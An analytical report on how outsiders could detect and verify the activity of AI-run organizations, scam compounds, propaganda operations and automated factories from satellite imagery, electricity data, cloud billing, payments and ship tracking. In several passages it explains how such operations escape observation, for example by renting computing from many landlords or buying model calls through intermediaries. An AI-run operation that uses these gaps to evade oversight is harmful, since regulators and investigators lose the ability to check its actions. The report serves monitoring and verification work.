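The largest data centers, which the industry calls hyperscale, draw 100 MW or more and are hard to mistake for smaller sites. An organization that needed one would spend billions of dollars, and its suppliers, lenders and neighbours would probably know about it before it was visible in satellite images.

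The number of possible hiding places grows quickly as sites get smaller. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate by Konstantin Pilz and Lennart Heim of 335 to 1,325 data centers above 10 MW worldwide (70% confidence interval), and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 MW. Pilz and Heim gave no estimate for sites above 1 MW, but that count must fall between the other two counts.

These counts are three years old, so they miss most of the AI data centers built since, including Colossus and Abilene. Pilz and Heim also thought the larger category was probably an undercount, because they lacked data on Chinese sites and on those that companies run for themselves. The counts cover data centers of every kind, most of which had little to do with AI in 2023, so they are a rough guide to how many buildings an investigator would have to sort through rather than to how many AI companies exist.

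Electricity companies could help identify data centers, because a data center's demand stays nearly flat day and night, whereas most shops and offices use much less after closing. But cold stores, telephone exchanges and some factories also have flat demand. A customer drawing 10 MW could instead be a paper mill, a smelter or one of the 137 bitcoin mines the US government has identified. A data center drawing 100 kW is one of millions of medium-sized commercial customers, so the utility would have to examine how their demand varies over the day just to list the possible data centers.

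Whether an AI-run company becomes visible to remote sensing may depend more on whether it rents or builds than on how much work its agents do. Even if it grew to use 50 MW of computing, it could spread that among ten landlords and have no site of its own. XTX built its campus because it had outgrown the space it could lease, but a company that buys its computing as model calls can leave the provider to find the space.

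### What a cloud company's bills could show

The provider's billing records are probably the most useful evidence about a business that rents its computers. A cloud company normally knows which account rented which machines, for how long and in which region. A model provider records when each call was made, which model was used and how many tokens it processed. Even the smallest customer gets an invoice, so the 10 MW limit on satellite detection doesn't apply to these records.

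Investigators could use these records to test claims that they can't test with images. An invoice from Google could confirm what Tuutti reports about Mona's token costs. If a company said that agents had handled 50,000 customer requests in a month, but its accounts showed only 500 model calls, either the claim would be false or the company would have another provider. Calls through the night and at weekends would be consistent with agents working on their own, while calls that stopped whenever staff went home would suggest that people were using the model as an assistant.

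A bill would not show who made the final decision. Luna presumably used tokens when it recommended a dismissal, but the invoice did not list the people at Andon Labs who reviewed the recommendation. Skyfall's own records would be more informative, because Steve stores the rule that applied to each decision and the checks it required. An auditor could use them to see which refunds Steve issued automatically and which the owner approved. Comparing the recorded times with the provider's records would make it harder for Skyfall to invent decisions afterwards.

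Intermediaries can also hide a business from the model provider. In September 2026, Andon Labs announced Pion, a platform that lets people hand a company over to its agents, which have access to email, banking and a web browser. If Andon Labs buys the model calls for all these companies, Anthropic or Google may see one large customer instead of a hundred small ones. An investigator would then need Andon Labs' records to tell the companies apart.

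Most providers keep their customers' records confidential, although a court or regulator can sometimes demand them. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for verifying international agreements on AI. Two include identity checks on computing providers' customers, and five include reports on the amount of computing that organizations use. But the proposals mainly address the development of dangerous models, not shops. Their lowest monitoring threshold is 16 H100 chips, which draw about 20 kW in Nvidia's standard servers. That is nearly 50 times the 0.42 kW estimated for a business making 10,000 calls a day.

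## Online fraud and propaganda: from staffed compounds to software

Sending a fraudulent or propaganda message requires only an account and an internet connection, and produces no signal that a remote sensor could recognize. Large fraud and propaganda operations have been visible mainly because they employed many people, who need office space and sometimes housing. If AI agents write the messages instead, most of that footprint could disappear.

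### Compounds on the Thai border

Criminal groups run online fraud from walled compounds along Myanmar's border with Thailand. Workers pose as lovers or investment advisers and build a target's trust before asking for money. Recruiters lure many of these workers with false job offers, and the groups then hold them by force and confiscate their passports.

Ruser (2025), in *Scamland Myanmar*, a study for the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, combined satellite images with local reporting to locate 27 compounds around the town of Myawaddy. There had been 11 in 2021, according to The Strategist's *Cyberfraud epicentre* (2025), the institute's own summary. Ruser then measured the built-up land inside the compounds in successive images. Since the military coup of February 2021 it had grown by an average of 13.5 acres (5.5 hectares) a month. Over four and a half years, that comes to

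13.5 acres × 54 months ≈ 730 acres, or about 295 hectares.

The average is more reliable than the figure for any single month because clouds hide the area during the monsoon, and several months of construction then appear at once in the first clear image. The study also measures only the ground area buildings cover, which understates the working space because most of the scamming happens in multistorey blocks.

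The images alone could not show what the buildings were for. *Scam Compounds in Myanmar* (2026), by Myanmar Witness, a project that investigates abuses through open sources, lists 137 suspected sites in Myanmar and nearby countries. It classes nine as "certain" and nine as "almost certain". A site with visible fortifications can rank no higher than "possible" unless a news report or social media post links it to fraud, and 60 of the 137 sites are classed as "possible".

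### What the fences, lights and dishes showed

Most of the compounds that Ruser examined have a complete perimeter fence and watchtowers, and many have a fortified checkpoint at the gate. These features are evidence of confinement. An ordinary business park has little use for watchtowers, particularly beside internal fences, where Myanmar Witness found them at a compound called Huanya Park. But fraud itself does not require these features. Ruser writes that the industry needs only "some computers and an empty office building".

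Dormitories suggest how many people a site could hold, but not how many are there. *Inside a huge compound on Thailand-Cambodia border where 10,000 workers scammed people* (Wu, 2026) describes an 80-hectare complex at O'Smach in Cambodia. With 10,000 workers, it had about 125 per hectare. At that density, the 295 hectares added around Myawaddy would hold about 37,000 people. The Citizen's *Myanmar scam cities booming despite crackdown* reports that a senior Thai police official thought the border compounds might hold up to 100,000. The two figures are compatible because the lower one leaves out buildings that already existed in 2021 and applies a density for the whole O'Smach site to Ruser's measurement, which counted only built-up land.

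Night-time light was more informative here than it is at a data center, because people, unlike servers, need lighting. Thailand began restricting electricity and fuel supplies to the compounds in early 2025, and Ruser's maps show a marked fall in brightness around Myawaddy over the following months. By May, Thai officials reported that the scam centers had almost returned to their previous level, with generators making up for the lost supply. The maps showed that the restrictions had an effect, but not how much fraud they prevented, because a compound can turn off its street lamps and still run phones and laptops from a generator.

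Thailand also cut internet connections, and the compounds' operators turned to Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service. The Japan Times (2025) reports that photographs of KK Park, one of the largest compounds, show nearly 80 dishes on a single roof. The dishes are harder to identify from orbit because each is about half a metre long, or less than two pixels in a 30-centimetre image. Myanmar Witness says only that the white objects on roofs at a newer site, Qingsong Park, suggest Starlink. Some appeared before the buildings under them were finished, so they can serve as an early sign that a site is meant for online work.

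A satellite dish looks the same whether or not it is connected. SpaceX said in late 2025 that it had cut off more than 2,500 terminals in Myanmar. *Myanmar has declared a 'zero tolerance' policy for cyberscams* (Kinetz, 2025) quotes a worker whose company lost three of its terminals while a fourth kept working.

Connection records can fill this gap by showing that someone is online at a site. In 2026 the International Justice Mission, an anti-trafficking group, found at least 25 new compounds in satellite images of areas deeper inside Myanmar. Device data placed Starlink connections at 13 or more of them between March and May, according to *How global scammers in Myanmar use US tech to fleece people*, an investigation by the Associated Press and the television programme Frontline, republished by the Burmese news site DVB.

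None of these traces showed whom the workers were defrauding or how much money they took. At O'Smach, reporters saw the scripts during a visit that the Thai military arranged. Freight was also uninformative. Drivers taking sealed containers from a Thai port to Shwe Kokko, another compound town, told DVB they did not know what was inside, and customs rules exempt such transit cargo from inspection.

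### Counting demolished buildings at KK Park

Myanmar's military announced a raid on KK Park in October 2025 and then began to demolish it. The military gave exact numbers of buildings, which outsiders could compare with images.

| Official claim | Independent evidence |
|---|---|
| November 2025: all buildings "are being demolished" | 22 destroyed and about 80 damaged or probably damaged |
| 17 November: all 148 buildings in one zone demolished | At least 109 destroyed by 23 November, of which 31 had collapsed |
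| 13 December: 413 of the park's 635 buildings demolished | Most buildings wholly or partly intact on 4 December |

The first row's count comes from an AFP analysis, reported by Myanmar Now, of satellite images in which cloud hid some areas. The second comes from Myanmar Witness' *Investigation into the destruction of KK Park II*, which also used videos and photographs taken on the ground.

The military's claim of 148 demolished buildings was wrong, or at best used "demolished" very loosely. Excavators had knocked out the walls of many buildings but left the steel frames, roofs and staircases, and some buildings still had their ceiling lights. A significant number were still standing in the first week of December, and Myanmar Witness suspects that someone may intend to restore them. An interim official statement, *Buildings demolished in KK Park*, gave the number as 110, close to the independent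 count of 109, so the military's figures were accurate for a while if gutted buildings count as demolished.

The December comparison is weaker evidence because the image was taken nine days before the claim was made, and demolition was spreading at the time. The government said that all 635 buildings were gone by 9 January 2026.

Even a perfect count of ruined buildings would not have measured the effect on fraud, because the workers had left. About 1,500 had gone to Thailand through official channels, out of a workforce estimated in the tens of thousands. One company moved dozens of staff with their computers and Wi-Fi equipment to Huanya Park, about three kilometres away, and more than 200 African workers went to a compound called Apollo. Sentinel-2 images of Apollo from February 2025 and March 2026 show only limited construction, but the arrival of 200 more people in existing buildings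 would not be visible in them.

Some of the industry has since become harder to recognize. 红星新闻's *妙瓦底电诈园区死灰复燃* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes a suspected new site at Thitkate that was bare ground in June 2026 and had a cluster of buildings by August. It also reports that at least 1,500 people work in fraud from an upmarket housing development in Shwe Kokko. DVB reports that many of the newer compounds look like blocks of flats. Elsewhere, *A World of Deceit* (Amerhauser and Goodwin, 2026) reports scam centres in villas, small offices and prisons, so the business does not need fenced compounds, though they are its most visible form.

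### An office in St Petersburg

The Internet Research Agency, a Russian company that posted political messages under false identities, never had much of a visible footprint. In the mid-2010s it occupied a four-storey office building at 55 Savushkina Street in St Petersburg, which would have looked like any other in a satellite image. Its employees went home after their shifts, so it needed no dormitories or watchtowers.

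Former staff and journalists exposed the Internet Research Agency. Lyudmila Savchuk took a job there in early 2015, copied documents, filmed inside and gave the material to reporters. Adrian Chen's *The Agency*, published in The New York Times Magazine that June, put the workforce at about 400 and described twelve-hour shifts with quotas for posts and comments.

American prosecutors alleged in a February 2018 indictment that more than 80 employees were working on the American operation by July 2016, and that the wider project's budget had passed $1.25 million a month by September. None of the Russian individuals charged has stood trial, so no court has tested these figures. Yevgeny Prigozhin, the businessman accused of funding the agency, said in 2023 that he had founded it.

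Outsiders learned the scale of the agency's output from the platforms. Facebook told Congress that the agency had published about 80,000 posts in two years, and that as many as 126 million people might have seen them or material derived from them. These figures did not measure persuasion. Gregory Eady and colleagues (2023) compared survey answers with Twitter data and found no measurable link between seeing the agency's tweets and changes in political attitudes or voting. Even with a perfect view of the building, an outsider would have had to infer the agency's output from its staff, and then its effect on opinions from that output.

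### AI at the workers' desks

Workers in the compounds now use AI. Duncan Okindo, a Kenyan who spent four months in KK Park, described workers using ChatGPT there, according to Insurance Journal's *ChatGPT Was Used ‘to Help Scammers Do Their Thing’* (2025). The Associated Press and Frontline found specialized software, built mainly on ChatGPT and Google's Gemini, that lets scammers write in dozens of languages and lets their bosses monitor them. One trafficked worker, Safeer Mohammed Koorimannil, said he chatted with more than 100 people through dozens of profiles on a typical shift. Records he smuggled out list about 50,000 targets in one month, or roughly 1,700 a day. Most of those contacts probably never went beyond an opening message.

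AI developers have found similar uses in their own records. In August 2025 Anthropic reported a Telegram bot with more than 10,000 monthly users that offered AI tools for romance scams. In October OpenAI reported that scam centres, including one probably in Myanmar, were using ChatGPT for office administration as well as messages.

Propaganda provides the closest example of AI making operating decisions. In April 2025 Anthropic described a commercial service that ran more than 100 political personas on Facebook and X. Its operators used Claude to write comments and to decide when each account should comment, like or share. A person at the Internet Research Agency would once have made those choices. But people still found the clients and set up the system. In June 2025 OpenAI reported another operation, which it thought had probably originated in China. The operators had asked ChatGPT to write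 performance reviews of their work, so the operation had not replaced its employees.

These reports cover only what each developer could detect among its own users, so a group running an open-weight model on its own computers would not appear in them.

### How far AI has replaced people

AI can probably do much of the work in romance scams. Gressel and colleagues (2025) interviewed 145 insiders for *Love, Lies, and Language Models* and concluded that 87% of the labour is structured conversation that software could take over. In their small, week-long experiment, 46% of participants complied with a request from an AI system, compared with 18% for human operators. The experiment did not test whether strangers would hand over their savings.

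The available figures, however, give no sign that staffing has collapsed. Myanmar Witness cites a United Nations estimate from February 2026 that at least 300,000 people were being forced to work in online scams across the region. An earlier estimate quoted by Ruser was more than 200,000. The two estimates may use different methods, so they do not prove that the workforce grew by half. In July 2026 the UN's migration agency said its caseload of people trafficked into scam centres was growing, according to Associated Press' *Criminal gangs increasingly lure people to work in online scam centers* (2026).

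The agency's head, Amy Pope, said the gangs were seeking people who often spoke English very well and had degrees, according to Associated Press' *UN Warns of Growing Trafficking Pipeline to Online Scam Centers* (2026). Fluent English is one of the easiest skills to get from a language model, so the gangs would have less reason to recruit for it if AI had already taken over the conversations.

Job advertisements support the same conclusion. 红星新闻 cites an unattributed count of more than 9,300 advertisements since the Myawaddy compounds revived, about 84% of them for work targeting Americans. One sought 100 men and women for a new centre at about 20,000 baht (roughly $600) a month. The count covers postings rather than jobs, and some may have been repeats or attempts to replace workers lost in the raids.

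Compounds advertise for a job that AI created, the "AI model", a person who acts as the visible face of an AI-assisted scam. A target may want a video call after weeks of affectionate messages, and Myanmar Witness cites a report of Chinese models who were paid to sit in on such calls without understanding what the calls were for.

Forced labour may also slow the replacement of workers by software, because a compound that pays its captives little or nothing saves much less by automating than a firm that pays wages. The compound still has to feed, house and guard its captives, however, so its operators have some incentive to automate.

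AI has taken over much of the translation and drafting, and in at least one propaganda service it also chooses when to post. It has probably increased the number of targets each worker can handle. None of the figures compares one operation's staff before and after it adopted AI, so the number of jobs replaced is unknown. The total number of workers does not appear to have fallen.

New operations may need fewer people from the start. *Researchers Warn of AI-Enhanced Phone Fraud Ecosystem* (Muncaster, 2026) quotes the security company Human Security as saying that AI is dramatically lowering the barriers to running a phone farm, a bank of phones used for fraud. Human Security sells protection against such fraud, so it has an interest in the warning. But a phone farm can fit in an ordinary room and needs no dormitory.

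### The electricity for a million messages

Suppose that an organization sends one million AI-written messages, and each takes 0.3 watt-hours, half of Ostrovsky's estimate for a 100-word prompt. The electricity is

1,000,000 × 0.3 Wh = 300,000 Wh = 300 kWh.

An average American home uses about 29 kWh a day, so this is about ten days' supply. Spread over a month, it averages 0.42 kW. One building at Abilene would use the same amount of energy in about seven seconds at full load.

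The conclusion would hold even if the assumption were wrong by a large factor. At 10 watt-hours each, as for an agent's longer calls, the total would be 10,000 kWh, about what one home uses in a year. The data center's load varies by far more than that.

People would use more electricity for the same output. Suppose that an employee of the Internet Research Agency could write 200 posts and comments in a twelve-hour shift, about twice the quota that Chen reported. If a desktop computer and screen draw 100 watts, the calculation is

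1,000,000 ÷ 200 = 5,000 shifts

5,000 × 12 hours × 0.1 kW = 6,000 kWh,

or 20 times as much as the AI system at 0.3 watt-hours a message, before counting the lights and heating. Five thousand shifts also require a building, a payroll and employees who might talk to a journalist.

No sensor could isolate the 300 kWh from the rest of a data center's heat. An office that replaces its workers with software may leave nothing to observe, whereas a factory would still have machines and freight. Evidence from former staff, such as Savchuk's, would also become rarer, though the software's developers and customers could still leak its records.

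### Evidence that would remain

Platforms would still see the accounts. Meta said in December 2025 that it had taken down 2,000 Facebook accounts used by scammers in Myanmar, and Facebook's records revealed the reach of the Internet Research Agency. Platforms can compare when accounts were created, which devices they use and whether they post the same material. Better AI could make repeated material a weaker clue, because a model can word every message differently. The company that supplies the model may also have a record of each prompt, as the threat reports show.

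Connection data can link accounts to places. According to the San Mateo Daily Journal's *Methodology for AP/'FRONTLINE' investigation into how US tech is abused*, reporters examined more than 200,000 connections made by devices at four compounds. This worked because the devices were in known compounds. If an AI system ran on rented servers, the same analysis would lead to a cloud company.

Payments are harder to eliminate, since fraud requires money to reach someone. TRM Labs, a company that traces cryptocurrency, calculated for the same investigation that scammers who bought the specialized AI tools had taken in tens of millions of dollars. This kind of estimate measures takings directly, which an image of a compound cannot do. The true total is higher if the scammers also used wallets that the analysts had not linked to them. Propaganda often leaves no similar payment record, because its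 targets pay nothing.

Victims' reports provide the widest coverage, but many people never report a loss. The UN put losses in the Asia-Pacific region at between $88.3 billion and $114.1 billion in 2025, according to Geo News' *Crime gangs snare more than $88bn in scams in Asia-Pacific, says UN* (2026). For the United States in 2024, the FBI reports losses of more than $16 billion, while the Federal Trade Commission estimates nearly $200 billion. Much of the twelvefold difference arises because the FBI adds up the complaints it receives, while the commission tries to include unreported losses. Victims can usually say what they paid and which account contacted them, but few could tell whether a person or a program wrote the messages.

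## Factories and warehouses with few workers

A factory that replaces its workers with machines still needs a building, electricity, materials and lorries, so it keeps more of its physical footprint than an online fraud operation that does the same. But some well-known methods of assessing a business from above rely on people's cars or the lighting they need to work, and these methods become less reliable as workers leave. The phone maker Xiaomi and the retailer Amazon run two of the best-documented automated operations. People manage both companies, and both still employ many workers at their automated sites.

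### Xiaomi's "dark factory"

Xiaomi opened its phone plant in Beijing's Changping district in 2024. Journalists often call it a dark factory because its robots navigate with sensors and radar and could work with the lights off. According to All About Industries, Xiaomi now uses the term less because many media outlets prefer to focus on the drawbacks of such automation.

Accounts of the plant's workforce differ. BGR's *Xiaomi's Dark Robot Factory Can Make A Phone Every Second Without People* reports that no workers are on site. Xiaomi's founder, Lei Jun, claimed only that "100% of the key processes are automated". New Atlas noticed a few people in gowns and caps in one of the company's videos. *Inside Xiaomi’s near-fully automated factory that assembles a smartphone in 6 seconds* (Duc, 2026) reports that workers load components into machines and move finished phones to the packaging equipment.

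The most detailed figures come from Schmidt (2026), in *Factory visit at Xiaomi*, written after a tour at the company's invitation. Schmidt puts automation at 81% and gives this comparison:

| | Conventional line | Xiaomi's line |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 600 m | 310 m |
| Phones per hour | 300 | 600 |
| Employees | 450 | 220 |

If each of the plant's 11 lines had 220 employees, the total would be 2,420, or more if the 220 covers only one shift. BGR's claim is therefore wrong, but the exact number of employees is uncertain. Xiaomi banned photography during Schmidt's visit and supplied the pictures for both articles. A group from Tsinghua University also toured the production line in April 2025. Visitors can confirm that the line exists and that people work on it, but the percentages and staff numbers appear to come from Xiaomi.

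The production figures do not fit together either. Xiaomi gives the plant's full capacity as more than 10 million phones a year, which is about one every three seconds. But 11 lines working around the clock at Schmidt's speed would make far more:

11 × 600 phones × 8,760 hours ≈ 58 million phones a year.

If each of the 11 lines made 600 phones an hour, they would need to run only about four hours a day to make 10 million a year. Perhaps some lines make parts rather than whole phones, or only the newest line reaches that rate. Xiaomi's early slogan of "one phone per second" would mean about 32 million a year, and SlashGear's *How Xiaomi's Dark Factory Robots Can Pump Out A Phone* calls it a bit of an exaggeration. An outsider checking the plant's output would first have to decide which of these claims to test.

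### Amazon's million robots

Amazon had more than a million robots and about 1.5 million employees in October 2026, according to *Amazon Has Now Deployed Over 1 Million Robots* (Wilkins, 2026). Most of the robots move goods around. Only a few thousand are arms that can pick up products or parcels, though Amazon plans to more than double that number this year.

Picking is still difficult for robots. Huxiu, a Chinese business news site, reports that Vulcan, an arm that takes products from crowded shelves, succeeded in 4,690 of 5,157 attempts (90.9%) between January and March 2025. In about 19% of requests, the software could not plan a pick and passed the job to a person. If all the remaining requests led to attempts, Vulcan completed about 73% of requests.

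Journalists have confirmed that people still work in the warehouses. Stenlund (2026), in *Robotar dominerar på Amazons lagergolv*, describes a site of about 130,000 square metres in Tracy, California, where hundreds of robots carry goods and sort parcels while staff do more monitoring, maintenance and troubleshooting. Fortune's (2024) tour of a warehouse near Nashville started late because staff were repairing a robotic system that had broken down.

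It is less clear whether the number of workers will fall. Amazon expects its most automated warehouse, in Shreveport, Louisiana, to employ 2,500 people when it is fully running. The company told Quartz that the site needs 30% more people in maintenance and engineering roles, but its total workforce could still be smaller. An Amazon manager named Brady told Fortune (2025) that a warehouse with 1,000 employees would not need fewer as robots took on more work. But *Amazon Plans to Replace More Than Half a Million Jobs with Robots*, a university blog post relaying a press report, describes Shreveport as a template for future warehouses. GeekWire cites an average of about 670 employees per Amazon facility in 2024. When asked whether robots might eventually replace warehouse jobs, including his own, a senior manager at Tracy replied "Who knows?", according to IBTimes UK.

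The million robots work under a roof, so none of them is visible from orbit. An observer can only look for signs outside the building, and automation affects these signs in different ways.

| Sign | Where it comes from | Likely effect of removing most workers |
|---|---|---|
| Cars outside a shop | Mainly customers | Little |
| Cars outside a factory | Mainly staff | Falls, even if output rises |
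| Light at night | Lamps in buildings, yards and car parks | May fall |
| Warm roofs and equipment | Machines, heating and sunlight | Mostly remains |
| Lorries, stockpiles and ships | Materials and products | Remains |

### Cars outside shops

Sam Walton, the founder of Walmart, used to fly over his shops and count the cars outside. Katona, Painter and colleagues (2024), in *On the Capital Market Consequences of Big Data*, tested a modern version of this method. They used counts that the company RS Metrics had made from satellite images of 67,078 shops belonging to 44 large American retailers between 2011 and 2017. For each retailer they calculated

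fill rate = parked cars ÷ parking spaces,

and compared it with the same quarter a year earlier, using only shops with images from both periods. In the third quarter of 2016, for example, 1,210 Target shops had an average total of 156,977 cars in 595,340 spaces. That gives a fill rate of 26.4%, down from 26.9% a year before.

Changes in parking helped to predict retailers' sales. When growth in a retailer's parking fill rate was one standard deviation (4.9 percentage points) higher, its sales at existing shops grew 0.8 percentage points faster, a substantial difference given average sales growth of 1.3%. Decreases in parking were nearly three times as informative as increases.

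Investors could also have profited from the counts. Katona and colleagues simulated buying shares in the 25% of retailers where parking grew most and betting against the 25% where it grew least. Over the three days around each company's results, the first group beat comparable shares by 1.66% and the second fell behind by 3.10%. The 4.76% difference barely changed after subtracting the cost of borrowing shares.

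This method counts customers' cars, and RS Metrics left out the spaces where employees probably parked. A shop that replaced its staff with robots could still have a full car park, but a warehouse that sends out parcels has no customers' cars to count.

Counting staff cars could be a seriously misleading way to estimate a factory's output. By Schmidt's figures, Xiaomi's line makes twice as many phones as a conventional one with about half the employees. If the same share of employees drove to work at both, an analyst who assumed that output was proportional to the number of cars would underestimate Xiaomi's production by a factor of four.

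Staff car parks are more useful for checking claims about employment. An observer could test Brady's prediction by counting cars during each shift at the same Amazon warehouses for several years. New bus services or car sharing would distort the result, but a steady fall across dozens of sites would be hard to explain without job losses.

### Factories that can work in the dark

A factory's brightness at night is a better indicator of its size than of whether it is working. In *Measuring firm activity from outer space*, Bilicka and Seidel (2026) compared the light from 684 factories belonging to the world's 20 largest car manufacturers with the revenue that the manufacturers' subsidiaries reported. The light measurements came from VIIRS, the sensor with 500-metre pixels.

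Subsidiaries with 1% more light had about 0.8% more revenue. Light alone accounted for 37% of the differences in average revenue between subsidiaries, and light, country and parent company together accounted for 71%. Light explained only about 10% of the changes in a subsidiary's revenue over time.

When car factories closed completely during the pandemic in early 2020, their light fell by at most 14% in the following week. Most of the light therefore came from fixed infrastructure, possibly including street lamps and security lights, that stayed on without production.

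This small drop is the only part of the signal that shows whether people are at work, but a factory could produce the same drop without stopping production. If it sent its night shift home, switched off the lights in its halls and car park, and let the robots continue, it would look from orbit like one of the closed car factories. Xiaomi's plant could be mistaken for a closed factory only if it really does run unlit, but its hundreds of employees presumably need light.

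The plant would also be hard to measure individually. It covers 81,000 square metres, about a third of one VIIRS pixel, so light from its neighbours would mix with its own.

If a bright factory reports low revenue, that could be a reason to inspect the company's accounts, but it is not good evidence of false reporting. Utah State Magazine described an earlier version of Bilicka and Seidel's study as finding that some companies' financial reports did not match their real production, but the 2026 article attributes most of the gap between predicted and reported revenue to differences between countries and between manufacturers. The largest errors were also more common in built-up areas, where light from other buildings can spill into the measurement.

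### Heat from 28,236 factories

Machines need electricity or fuel even in the dark, so heat should be a better sign of production than light. Xue, Zhang and Zhao (2025), in *Nowcasting Firms’ Operating Activities from Satellite Data on Thermal Infrared Radiation*, tested this on 2,959 Chinese manufacturers listed on the stock market. They located the firms' 28,236 factories and measured their heat in Landsat images from 2014 to 2022. To remove the effect of weather and season, they subtracted the temperature of nearby land without buildings or crops:

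production heat = factory temperature − temperature of bare land within 5 km.

Across a large sample of the factories, the average difference was 3.2 °C. Xue and colleagues averaged the results for each firm and calculated the change from the same quarter a year earlier.

Xue and colleagues first checked that the measure responded to known events. During 56 temporary shutdowns, the temperature difference between factory and bare land shrank by an average of 0.26 °C, or 24%. It shrank by 89% at a yeast factory in Xinjiang, but they had chosen that case partly because the region has few clouds. The average is a better guide, and it means about three-quarters of the difference remained after production stopped. Some of what remained probably came from sunlight, which heats roofs and paving differently from soil.

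Firms whose factories had warmed tended to sell more afterwards. An increase of one standard deviation in the heat measure was associated with sales growth 0.52 to 0.57 percentage points higher in the next quarter. Xue and colleagues also report the lower figure as a 5.3% increase, meaning 5.3% of the median firm's 9.8% growth rate, not an extra 5.3% in sales. Operating profit margins were about 0.11 percentage points higher. The heat measure predicted sales up to three quarters ahead but had no significant link with sales in the same quarter, which makes sense if firms make goods some time before they sell them.

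The relationship is far too weak for checking one company's accounts. Sales growth varied between firms and quarters with a standard deviation of 53 percentage points, about a hundred times the effect of heat. The shutdowns also show how weak the relationship is. The study's estimate implies that a 24% fall in a firm's heat measure predicts sales growth only about 0.07 percentage points lower, although a firm that closed all its factories for a quarter would lose far more. The yearly comparisons evidently contain a lot of noise, which averages out across thousands of firms but not for a single one.

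The relationship would probably survive without workers, because people contribute little of the heat directly. A person gives off about 100 watts, so 2,420 employees, all present at once, would add 0.24 MW. Schmidt counts about 4,000 machines at Xiaomi's plant, which would give off 2 MW if they averaged 500 watts each. Removing the workers would also save some lighting and air conditioning, but most of the heat would remain.

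Heat would be harder to interpret while a factory is replacing workers with machines. New robots could make the factory warmer without increasing its output, and an analyst using last year's heat as a baseline could mistake automation for growth. Xue and colleagues did not compare factories by level of automation, but they found that heat and sales growth were much more strongly related among the most productive firms. In those firms, the same increase in heat went with 2.2 percentage points of extra sales growth instead of 0.4. This is mildly encouraging, since automated factories are often productive.

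A factory's heat signature probably depends more on what it makes than on how many people work there. 2 MW spread over Xiaomi's site is only about 25 watts per square metre, a small fraction of midday sunlight. A cement kiln, by contrast, heats rock to around 1,450 °C. Ben Arous (2024) used daily infrared images to detect whether each of about 500 cement plants was working, and an index built from the results estimated the industry's production better than standard forecasting models did.

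Heat also doesn't measure office work. Xue and colleagues repeated their test on the manufacturers' office buildings and found that the buildings' heat did not predict sales.

Thermal images are most useful when combined with images of night lights. A factory that goes dark but stays warm may have automated its night shift. If it cools down while the lights stay on, it has probably stopped production.

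### Lorries, stockpiles and waste

Robots have not reduced the need to move goods in and out. At Amazon's warehouse in Wilmington, Delaware, a robot takes containers of parcels to the dock door, where a person loads them onto a lorry, according to WHYY's *Why Amazon is doubling down on robots*. The warehouse would still need the lorry if a robot did the loading.

How much a count of lorries reveals depends on the product. If a boxed phone weighs half a kilogram, Xiaomi's annual output fills

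10,000,000 × 0.5 kg = 5,000 tonnes

5,000 ÷ 20 tonnes per lorry = 250 lorry loads,

or less than one a day. Incoming parts would add a few more, but a daily satellite image could easily miss them all. By contrast, a warehouse that sends out 300,000 parcels a day, with 2,000 in each trailer, needs 150 lorries daily just for deliveries. An observer could count the trailers at its docks and notice if half of them disappeared, though an image would not show whether they were full.

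Outdoor stockpiles are easier to measure. Analysts can estimate the volume of a heap of coal or ore from its shape, and count new cars parked outside a factory. Many oil tanks have roofs that float on the oil, so the shadow inside the rim shows how full the tank is. These estimates appear accurate enough to influence markets. Katona and colleagues cite a 2021 study which found that oil prices reacted more strongly to official inventory figures after cloudy weeks, when satellites had a poorer view of the tanks. But a growing heap can mean either more production or fewer sales, and satellites can't see products that are stored indoors, such as phones.

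Power lines and substations also stay in place, but, as at Colossus 1, they show how much power a site can draw rather than how much it uses. Waste is visible mainly in heavy industry, where mines and smelters leave heaps and ponds. A phone factory's scrap fits in a few containers, but records can help, since American rules require most shipments of hazardous waste to carry a document naming the producer, carrier and destination.

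### What ship tracking says about cargo

International rules require cargo ships of at least 300 gross tonnage on international voyages to carry a radio transponder for the Automatic Identification System (AIS), which was introduced to prevent collisions. The transponder broadcasts the ship's identity, position, speed and course every few seconds while the ship is moving. Receivers on the coast pick up signals from ships within roughly 70 kilometres, and satellites pick them up on the open ocean.

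Crews can switch off a ship's AIS transponder or make it send a false position. Radar satellites can still detect the ship, because a metal hull stands out clearly against the sea. Radar shows a ship's position and approximate length but not its name, so analysts match radar detections with AIS signals from the same time. A ship that appears only on radar may be hiding, but its signal could also have been lost among many others in a busy area.

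Neither method detects cargo directly. AIS messages include the ship's type, its destination and its draught, which is how deep it sits in the water. The crew enters the destination and draught by hand, so they can be out of date or false. If the draught is correct, an analyst can estimate the weight of cargo loaded in port:

added weight = area of the ship at the waterline × increase in draught × density of seawater.

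A bulk carrier with an area of 6,500 square metres that sits 5 metres deeper after loading has taken on about

6,500 m² × 5 m × 1.025 tonnes/m³ ≈ 33,000 tonnes.

If a ship loaded at an iron ore terminal, its cargo is almost certainly iron ore. Inferring cargo from the loading terminal works well for oil, coal and grain, which fill whole ships and leave from specialized ports.

It fails for manufactured goods in containers. A very large container ship has an area of about 20,000 square metres at the waterline, and AIS gives draught in steps of 10 centimetres. One step corresponds to

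20,000 m² × 0.1 m × 1.025 tonnes/m³ ≈ 2,050 tonnes,

which is more than the 1,890 tonnes of servers needed to house 100,000 Nvidia processors. An entire consignment that size could come aboard without changing the reported draught. Thousands of other companies may have containers on the same ship, and only the shipping documents show which box belongs to whom.

### Hiring people, contractors or robots

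An AI-run organization that sells software can grow without adding a building. To make or deliver physical goods, it has to pay a contractor, obtain robots, or hire people, as Luna did for its shop. All three create new evidence, but not necessarily under the organization's own name.

Robots need a place to work, electricity, spare parts and repairs, as well as factories to make them. Amazon is creating new production sites for its robots in Austin, Texas, and Greenwood, Indiana, according to InternetUA's *Amazon нарощує парк роботів і планує подвоїти кількість роботизованих рук* (2026). For now, sites that use robots also employ people. A $536 million robotic warehouse that Amazon plans in Australia will employ more than 1,000 people, according to Ofonagoro, Abdullahi and colleagues (2026), in *Inside Amazon's $536M Robotic Warehouse Where Humans Still Run the Show*.

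Robots are already so common that owning them does not distinguish an AI-run firm from others. The International Federation of Robotics, an industry association, counted about 4.7 million industrial robots in the world's factories at the end of 2024, more than 2 million of them in China. That total excludes most of Amazon's robots, because the association counts mobile robots separately.

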